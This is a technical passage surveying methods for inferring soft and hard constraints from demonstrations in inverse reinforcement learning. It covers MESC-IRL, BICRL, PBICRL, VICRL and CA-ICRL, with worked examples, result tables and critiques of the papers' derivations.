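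Without the entropy bonus, the equivalence fails even for soft constraints. Under the limit, the agent's only optimal policy is still to take the second action 75% of the time, for an average reward of 1.5. If a Lagrange multiplier λ replaces the limit, the maximum of the Lagrangian is 2 − λ/4 for λ up to 2 and 3λ/4 above that. Its minimum is 1.5, at λ = 2, so duality still gives the right reward. But at λ = 2 both actions have the same value, so every mixture is optimal, including always taking the second action, which exceeds the budget. The agent always takes the second action if λ is lower and never takes it if λ is higher. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the same counterexample with a reward of 1, where the critical multiplier is 1.

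One case changes gradually into the other. The table shows the penalty that produces 75% at several temperatures, and what happens if an observer overestimates this penalty by 0.05.

| Temperature | Price that gives 75% | Use of the second action if the price is 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 65% |
| 0.01 | 1.989 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 1.9989 | practically 0% |

For a nearly consistent demonstrator, then, a penalty that reproduces the behavior exists but is very hard to estimate accurately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a guarantee for their own problem, with known costs and an unknown reward, that depends on temperature in the same way. If the recovered policy falls short of the demonstrator's by at most ε, the average distance between the two policies is at most √(2ε/T). Keeping this bound at 0.1 requires an ε of 0.005 at a temperature of 1, but an ε of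 0.0000005 at a temperature of 0.0001. The number of trajectories in their guarantee grows with 1/ε², so it is a hundred million times larger at the lower temperature. This is a worst-case figure, and real tasks may need far fewer trajectories.

The equivalence also helps only if the model can express the penalty λc. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a grid of 36 cells, where the demonstrator could spend at most 2% of its time in each of two restricted areas. They learned rewards from the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure, and in one version allowed rewards only on the boundary cells. A learner that knew the limits reproduced the demonstrator's behavior almost perfectly, but one that had to express them through those rewards spent about 5% of its time differently, even in the original task.

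### The gradient of the likelihood

To learn the cost function, an observer needs to know how the probability of the demonstrations changes with it. Let φ(s, a) be a list of features, such as "the car is speeding" or "the robot is in cell 12", and let the penalty be a weighted sum of them, λc(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). By the formula for the policy, the log probability of an action is (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / T. Substituting the definition of Q and adding up over a trajectory, with step t weighted by γᵗ, makes almost all the V terms cancel, because each step adds the value of the next state and the next step subtracts it again. With unlimited data, the log-likelihood per trajectory is

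ℓ(w) = (1/T) { E_D[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − w · φ(sₜ, aₜ))] − E[V(s₀)] },

where E_D is the average over demonstrations and s₀ is the starting state.

The first term in the braces falls by the demonstrator's expected feature totals when w rises. The second term, V(s₀), is the best score a learner can achieve under the current penalty. When the penalty changes slightly, the learner's adjustment of its policy has no first-order effect on this score, since the policy was already optimal. The score therefore falls by the learner's own feature totals. Taking the difference gives

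∇ℓ(w) = (1/T) { E_π[φ(τ)] − E_D[φ(τ)] },

where φ(τ) is the discounted feature total of a trajectory. The gradient is the learner's expected features minus the demonstrator's, divided by the temperature. If the learner speeds more than the demonstrator does, the penalty on speeding should go up.

In the two-action example, the learner starts with w = 0 and takes the second action 88% of the time, while the demonstrator takes it 75% of the time. The gradient is 0.88 − 0.75 = 0.13, so the penalty w rises until it reaches 0.90, where the two percentages agree. The log-likelihood is concave in w, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

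Gaurav and colleagues' constraint step also raises the cost of behavior that the agent shows more often than the demonstrator, but it needs a value for the budget b as a stopping criterion. The gradient here doesn't need b, because it reaches zero when the agent's and demonstrator's averages match. However, it determines only the product λc. If the demonstrator had a budget and used all of it, b equals the demonstrator's average cost, but an observer can compute that average only after fixing the scale of c.

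### Learning the constraint and the policy together

Baert and colleagues turn this gradient into an algorithm for continuous states and actions. The algorithm first trains a policy with no cost, then trains a neural network to compress the states and actions of this policy and of the demonstrator into a short list of features φ. The learned cost function is λ · φ, where λ is a list of weights that corresponds to w above. The algorithm then alternates between improving the policy with PPO under the reward r − λ · φ and taking one gradient step on λ and the feature network. It resets any negative entry of λ to zero.

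Baert and colleagues prove that the alternation converges when the features are fixed, there are finitely many states and actions, and the policy adapts much faster than the weights. The proof relies on the dual problem being convex in λ. It does not cover a network that also learns the features, which all the large experiments use.

The budget is easy to misread. In their introduction to CMDPs, Baert and colleagues write the budget as α and explain that α = 0 means a hard constraint. In the method itself, α is a margin between the learner's features and the demonstrator's:

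maximize E_π[R(τ) + T H(τ)], subject to E_D[φ(τ)] − E_π[φ(τ)] ≤ α,

where R(τ) and H(τ) are the total reward and causal entropy of a trajectory. Taken literally, this inequality prevents the learner from showing much less of a feature than the demonstrator, which is the reverse of a limit. Their Lagrangian does something else. It adds λ · (E_D[φ(τ)] − E_π[φ(τ)] − α) with non-negative weights, and so enforces

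E_π[φ(τ)] ≤ E_D[φ(τ)] − α.

A positive α tightens this limit rather than loosening it. In the two-action example, setting α to 0.05 would limit the learner to using the second action 70% of the time, with a penalty of 1.15. A tolerance of 0.05 above the demonstrator's rate would allow 80%, with a penalty of 0.61.

The sign made no difference in the experiments, because Baert and colleagues set α to zero by hand in all of them. The limit on each feature is then the demonstrator's own average. This is a hard constraint only if that average is zero, which never happens with the learned features because the network's final layer outputs only positive numbers. If a demonstrator took the second action 75% of the time, the method would settle at 75%. With α = 0, it could therefore fit soft-constraint behavior by taking the budget implicitly from the data, but it does not report the budget or treat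 it as a quantity to learn.

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title in the journal *Machine Learning*. They now require the two feature averages to differ by at most α in either direction. The Lagrangian is the same as before, with non-negative weights, so it still enforces only the upper of these two limits. They state that the method supports soft constraints in theory, but that they have tested it only on hard ones.

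### Results on robots and highways

In the 2023 experiments, Baert and colleagues compared the method with two learners based on non-causal entropy and with an imitation learner. They first used a gridworld in which the environment sometimes replaces the agent's move with a random one. As the moves became more random, their method earned slightly less reward and violated the constraints slightly more often, while the two non-causal learners began to fail, as the shortcut example would suggest. The imitation learner always earned the most reward and violated the constraints most often.

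The next tests used five simulated robots. Four can move more easily in one direction, which the true constraint forbids. The fifth balances a pendulum and earns more reward on the side the constraint forbids. Their method earned more reward with fewer violations than the other three on the half-cheetah, the walker and the pendulum. All four methods did about equally well on the ant. On the swimmer, their method had the fewest violations, but the imitation learner earned more reward.

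The temperature mattered a lot on some robots. For several variants, the table gives the average reward at the chosen temperature, 0.0001, and the violation rate, which is the fraction of time steps that break a constraint. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Robot | Reward at T = 0.0001 | Violation rate at T = 0.0001 | At T = 0.00001 | At T = 0.01 | Without pre-trained features |
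|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,338 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,085 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 257 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Walker | 1,858 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 26 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

On the swimmer, dividing the temperature by ten raised the violation rate from 0.2% to 33%. Baert and colleagues suggest tuning the temperature automatically. Such low temperatures are reasonable for demonstrators who obey a prohibition, because any sufficiently high penalty then works. For demonstrators who use up a violation budget, the penalty would have to be accurate to within a tiny margin, as in the last rows of the earlier table, and no experiment tested whether the algorithm can learn the penalty that accurately.

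The violation rate also cannot show whether an agent breaks a rule as often as the demonstrator did. During evaluation, a trajectory ends at its first violation, so it contains at most one violating step, and the rate mostly reflects how early that step comes.

Two highway tasks, also based on the HighD recordings, come closer to soft constraints, though they weren't designed to. One sets a minimum distance to other vehicles and the other a maximum speed. The benchmark's designers chose both limits arbitrarily, and in some scenarios the simulated car breaks the limit before it acts. Even an agent trained with the true constraint could not avoid all violations. Baert and colleagues report that their method beat the others by a large margin on these tasks, and attribute this to the unpredictability of the traffic.

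They also transferred the cost function learned from the ant to an ant with two disabled legs and to a point robot rewarded for running in a circle. Both robots did slightly better with it than with the cost function from one of the non-causal learners, and much better than with those from the other two methods.

### A penalty with no budget

MESC-IRL, which stands for Max Entropy Inverse Soft-Constraint IRL, drops the budget altogether. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, introduced the method, and the 2022 paper whose definition of "soft constraint" came up earlier tests it in more detail. Both start with a nominal reward, R_N, which describes the task alone, and define the reward of the constrained world as

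R_C = R_N − R_R,

where the residual reward R_R is a non-negative penalty for each transition. The task is to find the R_R that makes the demonstrations most likely.

All three rewards are weighted sums of the same features, so the weights satisfy w_C = w_N − w_R. Raising a residual weight therefore lowers the corresponding weight in w_C, so the gradient for w_R is the learner's expected features minus the demonstrator's. This is the gradient derived above, without the factor 1/T. Since the nominal reward is known, the penalties are in its units. If the demonstrator had a budget, R_R would be an estimate of λc for that task.

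Glazier and colleagues describe their method as an adaptation of maximum causal entropy, but their formula for trajectory probability is the older, non-causal one. The difference may be small in their grids, where actions have a 10% chance of failing. It would matter more in environments with rare but severe accidents, where the older formula makes risky actions look attractive.

To compare penalties with absolute prohibitions, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the transition is constrained:

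ζ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_R − σ) / σ)), with σ = √((σ_N² + σ_C²) / 2),

where σ_N and σ_C are the standard deviations of the rewards in the nominal world and the learned constrained world. A penalty equal to σ gets a probability of 0.5, one of 2σ gets 0.73 and one of 3σ gets 0.88. A penalty of zero still gets 0.27, although they intended small penalties to have small probabilities. The formula also takes no account of the number of demonstrations, so the same estimated penalty gets the same probability whether it comes from ten trajectories or a thousand. These numbers are useful for ranking transitions, but they do not measure how certain the observer should be.

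### MESC-IRL in gridworlds

The first experiment uses a deterministic grid with hard constraints, taken from the 2019 work on maximum likelihood constraint inference. Glazier and colleagues drew ten sets of 100 demonstrations and counted a state as forbidden if ζ was at least 0.6, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4σ. They measured false positives (inferred constraints that do not exist) and how far the learner's trajectories diverged from the demonstrations. At this threshold, MESC-IRL did as well as or better than the earlier method. Thresholds above 0.7 produced fewer false positives, but the trajectories matched the demonstrations less closely because the learner ignored some real constraints.

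The soft-constraint experiments used random nine-by-nine grids with six blue cells, six green cells and six other constrained cells, with every penalty set to 50. A transition counted as a false positive if it had no true constraint and its estimated probability exceeded its true probability by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2, the method almost never added a false constraint, even from few demonstrations. The match with the demonstrated behavior improved with more demonstrations, whether or not actions could fail at random.

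They did not count missed constraints, arguing that demonstrations contain no information about a forbidden cell that no sensible route approaches. That is a fair reason, but a method that found no constraints would also have no false positives, so the match with the demonstrated trajectories is the more informative result.

The penalties in this test are soft by definition, but they produce nearly the same behavior as hard constraints. A straight step subtracts 4 from the reward, so an agent should accept up to twelve extra steps to avoid a penalty of 50, and detours that long are seldom necessary in a grid of this size. Most violations probably came from failed actions rather than deliberate choices. A penalty of 6 or 10 would have been a more difficult test, since the demonstrators would then have entered constrained cells on purpose.

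In the last experiment, Glazier and colleagues learned penalties from 50 demonstrations in one grid and used them as a starting point in another, with new positions for the start, the goal, the colors and the constrained cells. Over 50 repetitions, this learner converged faster, earned more reward and matched the new demonstrations better than one that started without learned penalties. The penalties transfer because they are attached to features, so a penalty on blue cells or on a certain action still applies after the cells have moved. However, the true penalty was 50 in both grids, which favored a model with fixed penalties, whereas a demonstrator with a budget might have a different penalty in each grid.

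The 2021 paper by Glazier and colleagues offers another explanation for occasional violations. It combines the learned constraints with multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person attends to one aspect of a choice at a time. In the paper's illustration, a student choosing lunch thinks about taste 55% of the time and health 45%, and preferences for the salad, burrito and pasta build up until time runs out or one reaches a threshold. Someone who decides this way may break a rule because their attention happened to stay on the goal, even if they have no budget for violations. All the methods in this section would still fit a penalty for violations to such a person's behavior.

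### Imitation without a cost function

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) take a more recent approach that uses no cost function. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, they train an agent to maximize reward and entropy while staying within a distance δ of the demonstrator's policy. They call the constraints hard if δ is zero and soft if it is positive. This is yet another use of the terms, since δ limits how far the agent may depart from the demonstrator, not how much cost it may incur. If the demonstrator speeds once a week, an agent with δ = 0 would too.

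The objective is justified by treating reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. In this framework, "this step was optimal" and "this step satisfied the constraints" are random events, and Bayes' rule is used to infer which trajectories are likely given that both occurred. The probability of satisfying the constraints depends on the cost, but it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving the demonstrator's occupancy measure multiplied by e raised to the reward. An observer therefore can't use this derivation to recover the cost or a budget. The formula for the probability of satisfying the constraints, 1 − e^C for a cost C, is also zero or negative for ordinary non-negative costs. In addition, the derivation assumes deterministic transitions, the case in which causal entropy makes no difference.

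The method copied careful behavior well. In a simulated marble maze with 40 demonstrated games, the agent broke a constraint 0.087 times per game on average. A learner that infers hard constraints averaged 1.54 violations per game with eight times as much training, and an agent that ignored the constraints averaged 1.99. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the entropy bonus from the imitation part of the objective, violations fell further, to 0.035 per game, but the agent no longer reached the goal from new starting positions. The demonstrations contained almost no violations, so these results provide little evidence of how well the method copies someone who uses a violation budget.

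## Bayesian methods

The methods so far return the cost function that best fits the demonstrations, even if many others fit almost as well. Bayesian methods instead give each candidate a posterior probability, which is its probability given the demonstrations.

Suppose a robot always takes a longer route to avoid a hallway two cells long. If the observer is looking for absolute prohibitions, the near cell, the far cell, or both may be off limits. All three explanations predict the same route, so an observer who considered them equally likely beforehand should still give each a probability of one third. Each cell is therefore off limits with probability two thirds. A planner can use these probabilities to decide to avoid both cells or to ask for a more informative demonstration. For example, if the far cell has a side door, a demonstration that starts outside that door will show whether the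 robot is willing to enter.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(constraint | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | constraint) × P(constraint).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood. The second is the prior, the probability the observer gave the constraint before seeing any data. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the prior is uniform, the most probable constraint is the one with the highest likelihood. The observer's best guess is then unchanged, but the observer also gets a measure of how many other guesses remain plausible.

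### A posterior worked by hand

In the two-action example, let 75 of 100 demonstrations take the second action. The observer knows the rewards, the temperature of 1 and the cost of 1, but not the budget b. If b is below 0.88, the agent takes the second action with probability b, so the log-likelihood is

75 ln b + 25 ln(1 − b).

If b is higher, the agent stays at 88%, whatever the budget.

| Budget | Log-likelihood | Times less likely than at 0.75 |
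|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −69.3 | 480,000 |
| 0.65 | −58.6 | 10 |
| 0.70 | −56.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | −56.2 | 1 |
| 0.80 | −57.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.85 | −59.6 | 29 |
| Above 0.88, or no limit | −62.7 | 640 |

With a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the posterior has 95% of its weight between about 0.66 and 0.82. The probability that the constraint is slack falls from 12% before the data to about 0.2% after. A smaller sample would provide much weaker evidence. With only four demonstrations, three of them costly, a budget of 0.75 would be just 1.3 times as likely as no limit.

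The last row of the table is a plateau where the likelihood is the same for budgets of 0.9, 5 and 500, so only the prior can distinguish them. The prior also determines how much total weight the plateau gets. After the same 100 demonstrations, raising the upper limit of the uniform prior from 1 to 10 raises the probability of a slack constraint to 12%, and raising the limit to 100 makes it 59%. A very wide prior therefore strongly favors the conclusion that the agent has no effective limit, even though it may look neutral.

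The likelihood is also flat in another direction if the observer does not know the cost of the second action, since multiplying cost and budget by the same number leaves the agent's choices unchanged. If the cost and the budget have independent uniform priors from 0 to 10, the posterior concentrates on budgets near 0.75 times the cost, and the posterior mean budget is about 5. If both priors run to 100 instead, the mean is about 50, because the data determine only the ratio of budget to cost, and the observer's choice of prior range determines their scale.

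The published methods reduce this freedom by restricting the cost, usually to values between 0 and 1. They then either fix the budget by hand or leave it out.

### BICRL: a flag for each state and a penalty

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Bayesian inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or BICRL. It gives each state a flag, which is 1 if the state is constrained and 0 if not, and it learns a penalty λ along with the flags. For a set of flags C, the posterior is

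P(C, λ | D) ∝ P(C, λ) Π exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where the product runs over the recorded choices in the demonstrations D, and Q and V are the soft values from the previous section, at a temperature of 1. Likelihoods of this exponential form often go by the name Boltzmann. Each recorded choice contributes its own factor, so BICRL can learn from partial trajectories and even from isolated state-action pairs. It also tolerates imperfect demonstrators, because a poor choice lowers the likelihood of a constraint without necessarily ruling it out.

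That tolerance depends on a finite penalty. Liu and colleagues, whose survey describes the model in detail, write the penalty as λ times the logarithm of an indicator that is 0 for a forbidden move. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so under this formula a single violation would rule out a constraint, whatever the size of λ. But they also call λ a penalty reward and describe how to estimate it, so a finite penalty for each violation is the more sensible reading.

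A seven-by-seven grid has 2⁴⁹ possible sets of flags, more than 500 trillion, which is too many to evaluate. BICRL instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution by taking a random walk through the candidates. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes this kind of sampler for a later method. The sampler starts with random flags and penalties. At each step it either flips one flag or adds a small random number to one penalty, then computes the new likelihood. It keeps the change if the likelihood has not fallen, and otherwise keeps it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. In the long run, the share of steps the sampler spends at each candidate approximates the posterior under a uniform prior.

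In the two-action example, such a sampler needs one flag and one penalty for the second action. With a flag of 1 and a penalty of 0.90, the log-likelihood is −56.2. Setting the flag to 0 would lower it to −62.7, so the sampler would accept that proposal about once in 640 attempts. With a flag of 1 and a penalty of 2, the log-likelihood is −69.3, so the sampler would accept the same proposal every time. While the flag is 0, the penalty has no effect on the likelihood, so the penalty drifts until the flag is 1 again.

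BICRL must solve the decision process again for each new candidate to obtain Q and V, which makes sampling slow. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints in parts of the state space and combines them. According to Liu and colleagues, this sampler still cannot handle continuous state spaces.

The survey also describes BICRL as using the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. This is ordinary Bayesian updating if each run uses new demonstrations, but reusing the same demonstrations would count the evidence twice. In the example, the factor of 640 in favor of a budget of 0.75 would then become about 410,000.

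The two usual ways to turn the samples into a single answer are to take the most probable combination of flags and penalty or to take the average. In the hallway example, all three combinations tie for most probable, while the average gives both cells a flag of two thirds. The average is more informative there, but a planner still needs a rule for whether two thirds is high enough to avoid a cell.

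Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. They also propose using the posterior to choose which demonstrations to request and to plan for several plausible constraints at once.

This model does not include a budget, but an observer could still compute one afterwards. Each sampled C and λ implies a policy, and each policy implies an average number of visits to flagged states. If the demonstrator had a budget and used all of it, these averages form a distribution over the budget b.

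### Learning severity from rankings

Papadimitriou and Brown's later method, preference-based BICRL (PBICRL), addresses both the running time and the limitation of using a single penalty. A self-driving car should avoid both tree branches and pedestrians, but hitting a pedestrian is far worse. PBICRL therefore gives each feature its own flag and penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown say earlier methods could not infer varying severity, although the penalty model of Glazier and colleagues also learned a separate penalty for each feature.

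A person sorts the recorded trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The method then treats every trajectory in a better group as preferable to every trajectory in a worse one. With 60 trajectories in each of three groups, a single ranking yields 10,800 comparisons. To score them, PBICRL uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, with an added margin m:

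P(i preferred to j) = exp(βRᵢ − m) / [exp(βRᵢ − m) + exp(βRⱼ)].

Here Rᵢ is the average reward per step of trajectory i, including any penalties, and β controls how consistent the person is. The formula uses only the totals of recorded trajectories, so the sampler never has to train a policy.

The margin m encodes how much better one group of trajectories is than another. With β = 1 and no margin, a lead of 2.9 in average reward gives the better trajectory a 95% probability of being preferred. With a margin of 2.9, the same lead gives only 50%, and reaching 95% takes a lead of about 5.8. A large margin therefore pushes the learned penalties further apart. The person specifies the relative sizes of the gaps between groups, for example that the second is four times the first, instead of setting m directly. Papadimitriou and Brown try several margins and keep those that reproduce this ratio.

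The first test of PBICRL used a point moving across a plane with two restricted regions, where the true penalties were 10 and 100. An older Bayesian method without flags wrongly penalized two features. PBICRL found the right two features even with all margins at zero, and its penalty estimates improved considerably once it was given the ratio between the gaps. A repeat of the test used a simulated robot arm and penalties of 20 and 100.

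The rankings limit the size of a penalty less than these results may suggest. If a feature appears only in the worst group, raising its penalty makes every comparison with that group more likely, so the likelihood has no maximum at any finite penalty. The sampler in this paper has no prior to limit the penalty. Information about severity therefore has to come largely from the person's judgment of the gaps, and the absolute scale also depends on β.

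Two further tests used simulated walking robots that lose reward beyond a certain point on a track. PBICRL had to find that point, which was at 8 for the half-cheetah and at 10 for the ant. The tests compared PBICRL with the alternating method of Gaurav and colleagues.

| Robot | Squared error, alternating method | Squared error, PBICRL | Time, alternating method | Time, PBICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
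| Half-cheetah | 69.7 | 0.07 | 5 h 44 min | 55 min |
| Ant | 103.4 | 0.20 | 6 h 18 min | 53 min |

The alternating method's squared errors of 69.7 and 103.4 correspond to distances of about 8.4 and 10.2. It thus put the boundary near the starting position in both tasks, as Papadimitriou and Brown note. PBICRL was off by less than half a unit and ran six to seven times faster.

However, the two methods had different information. PBICRL received 100 trajectories labeled good and 100 labeled bad, and the bad ones crossed the boundary. The alternating method received 200 good trajectories, some of which violated the constraint, without labels showing which. The results are a good reason to collect labeled violations when someone can supply them, but they do not show that the Bayesian part of the method made the difference.

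PBICRL has no violation budget either, and ranking individual trajectories is a poor way to infer one. The courier's rule, for example, limits the share of days on which the courier can use the school street, so the courier would have to rank whole months instead of single days.

### VICRL: a distribution over costs in continuous tasks

Sampling sets of flags is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), which replaces sampling with optimization. A neural network maps a state and an action to a distribution over their feasibility φ, where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how permissible the action is in that state, and the cost is 1 − φ.

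The distribution is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters that behave like counts of evidence for and against. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have an average of 0.8, but the second is only about a third as wide. Training looks for the distribution q that maximizes

E_q[ln P(D | φ)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term rewards feasibilities that make the demonstrations likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior, so it discourages the network from adding constraints or becoming certain without evidence. In practice, the method sums this divergence over recorded state-action pairs, which is easy to compute but treats each pair separately.

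During training, VICRL requires the agent to satisfy the sampled constraints, which makes the agent cautious when the samples disagree. The benchmark compared VICRL with a maximum entropy learner that uses the same kind of likelihood but returns a single constraint. The violation rate is the share of test runs that broke the true constraint, and the reward counts only what the agent earned without a violation.

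| Task | Violations, single constraint | Violations, VICRL | Reward, single constraint | Reward, VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40% | 0% | 3,025 | 3,806 |
| Ant | 0% | 2% | 8,546 | 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 127 | 93 |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 64 | 191 |
| Highway, speed | 31% | 24% | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Highway, distance | 41% | 31% | 2.2 | 4.6 |

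VICRL had fewer violations on six of the seven tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on five of them. This is reasonable evidence that tracking uncertainty leads to safer agents, but weaker evidence that VICRL finds the right constraint. In a separate test on seven-by-seven grids, most of the learners matched the demonstrator's policy well, but in most settings they marked too many cells as constrained.

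For the main tests, the benchmark's designers discarded every demonstration that contained a violation. They also ran a test in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories included violations, produced by making the demonstrator act at random some of the time. All methods got worse as the share rose, but the learner with a single constraint was more robust than VICRL. These random errors differ from violations under a budget, which follow a pattern because the demonstrator breaks the rule where doing so gains the most reward.

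VICRL takes its budget, ε, as an input, and the two-action example shows how much the policy depends on it. In the likelihood, φ multiplies the odds of an action, acting as a penalty of −ln φ. A feasibility of 0.41 for the second action reduces the odds from 7.39 to 3, just as a penalty of 0.90 did. The policy step, however, treats 1 − φ, or 0.59, as a cost limited by ε. If ε is 0.1, the agent may take the second action only 17% of the time, whereas the demonstrator took it 75% of the time.

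The algorithm then compares the agent with the demonstrator and adjusts φ, so training may lower the cost to about 0.13, where the agent is back at 75%. A different ε would lead to a different cost, but the learned numbers would still reflect a ratio of 0.75, with their scale set by the choice of ε.

### Constraints at a chosen level of confidence

In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to using the average of such a distribution as the constraint, because it may be less strict than the true constraint and need not change as demonstrations accumulate. Their method, CA-ICRL, lets the user choose a confidence level and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. In driving, a 90% setting would mean a following distance that is long enough with 90% confidence.

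They illustrate feasibility as the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe. For 90% confidence, the method uses the 10% quantile of the Beta distribution, the value that the true share exceeds with probability 90%. This is about 0.63 for Beta(8, 2) and about 0.75 for Beta(80, 20). Both distributions have an average of 0.8, but the estimate is much stricter when there is little data and loosens as evidence accumulates.

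The user can also find out whether there are enough demonstrations. If an agent that obeys the cautious constraint earns too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations and try again, or accept a lower confidence. On the walker, at 80% confidence, Subramanian and colleagues tried 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. Rewards rose with the number of demonstrations, while violations ended below 20% each time. With 150 demonstrations and confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, higher confidence brought fewer violations and less reward. They found 70% to 80% confidence a good compromise in their tasks.

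At a confidence of 70%, violation rates fell below 30% on four of the five simulated robots, but not on the pendulum. Subramanian and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the confidence level works as intended. If the constraint is strict enough 70% of the time and the agent obeys it perfectly, the average violation rate can't exceed 30%, but the test is fairly weak because any sufficiently cautious method would also pass. A more direct test compared predicted probabilities with the actual labels of 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories. CA-ICRL was better calibrated than VICRL on four robots and about equally good on the pendulum.

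Calibration matters because the widths of these distributions do not come directly from Bayes' rule. CA-ICRL trains its network to make the demonstrations likely under the chosen quantile, and the network's design makes the distribution narrower as it compares a trajectory with more demonstrations. The confidence also applies to one trajectory at a time, so if errors on ten trajectories were independent, 90% confidence in each would leave only a 35% chance of being right about all ten.

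All these comparisons take time, and Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly to very large sets of demonstrations. They also assume that demonstrators never make mistakes.

They classify CA-ICRL and VICRL as methods for soft constraints, and BICRL as a method for hard ones. But the budget in CA-ICRL is again a preset number, and they explain that people typically set it slightly above zero because a neural network's feasibilities never reach exactly 0 or 1. Such a budget allows for the network's inexact outputs, not for violations the demonstrator was willing to accept. The confidence level can't replace a violation budget, because it describes the observer's uncertainty about the rule. For example, an observer could be 99% sure that a courier may use the school street on half of all days.

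## Limits on the probability of violation

A budget limits the average cost but doesn't specify how that cost is spread. Suppose two couriers each make 20 trips on a budget of 3 units of cost per trip. The first incurs 2 units on ten trips and 4 on the other ten. The second incurs 1 unit on 19 trips and 41 on the last one.

| Courier | Average cost | Trips costing more than 10 | Average of the worst quarter |
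|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0% | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 5% | 9 |

Both couriers meet the budget exactly. Liu and colleagues point out that a limit on expected cost lets an agent enter states whose cost is far above the budget, provided it is unlikely to reach them.

A rule that at most 1% of trips may cost more than 10 would distinguish the two couriers, but it doesn't measure how far a trip exceeds that threshold. The last column shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which also reflects how bad the worst trips are. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses risk measures in both the objective and the constraints of ordinary reinforcement learning, where the costs are known.

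### What a budget implies for single trajectories

Let C be the total cost of a trajectory and d a threshold for it. If costs are never negative, a budget b on the average guarantees that

P(C ≥ d) ≤ b / d.

Costs are never negative, so the average cost is at least d · P(C ≥ d), which is Markov's inequality. With a budget of 3 and a threshold of 10, it guarantees only that at most 30% of trips reach the threshold, while the couriers' actual shares are 0% and 5%.

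Gaurav uses the same inequality in the other direction (the thesis calls it Chebyshev's, which is a related result about variances). To ensure that at least a share δ of trajectories stays within d, it is enough to set the budget to

b = d(1 − δ).

For a threshold of 10 and δ = 0.95, this gives a budget of 0.5, which is usually much stricter than necessary. If costs followed an exponential distribution, an average cost of about 3.3 would meet the 95% requirement. A budget as low as 0.5 is needed only in the worst case, where each trajectory costs either nothing or just over 10.

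An observer can reuse the alternating method for expected costs by giving it this smaller budget. The extra strictness only lowers the reward when training a safe agent, but it is a more serious problem for an observer. If a demonstrator uses the whole allowance and exceeds d on a share 1 − δ of trajectories, those trajectories alone add more than d(1 − δ) to the average cost. The demonstrator is then over the budget under the true cost function, so the constraint step has to reject that function and choose a smaller or different one.

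Gaurav shows such a failure in a gridworld where some starting cells are costly. The threshold is 0.99 and δ is 0.6, so the budget is 0.396. The indirect method did not recover the costly region over five training runs, which Gaurav attributes to the low budget. A demonstrator who started on a costly cell in 40% of episodes would average a cost of at least 0.4, already over the budget, before taking any action.

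### Alternating with a probability limit

The thesis also proposes a direct method, inverse probabilistic constraint learning. It keeps the two alternating steps but replaces the average cost with the probability of exceeding d. The policy step is

maximize J(π, r) over π, subject to P_π(C ≤ d) ≥ δ,

and the constraint step is

maximize over c the smallest P_π(C > d) among the policies in Π, subject to P_E(C ≤ d) ≥ δ,

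where P_π and P_E are probabilities over the trajectories of a policy π and of the expert.

The probability of violation is also the average of a number, which is 1 if the trajectory's total cost exceeds d and 0 if it doesn't. But this number is not a sum of separate costs for each step, so the best action can depend on how much cost the agent has already accumulated. Once the total passes d, breaking the rule again doesn't change the number, so the agent can do so freely for the rest of the trajectory. A policy can only take this into account if the state includes the cost so far, and the states in the thesis's gridworld and robot tasks don't include it.

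Gaurav states that, with finitely many policies, the alternation ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert's. The printed proof has a gap. It needs a cost function that permits the expert but rules out every policy found so far, and it uses a constant cost of (d + ε)(1 − γ) per step, for some small positive ε. Over an infinite trajectory this adds up to d + ε, so every policy, including the expert's, exceeds the threshold with certainty. The constraint step could therefore never produce this cost function.

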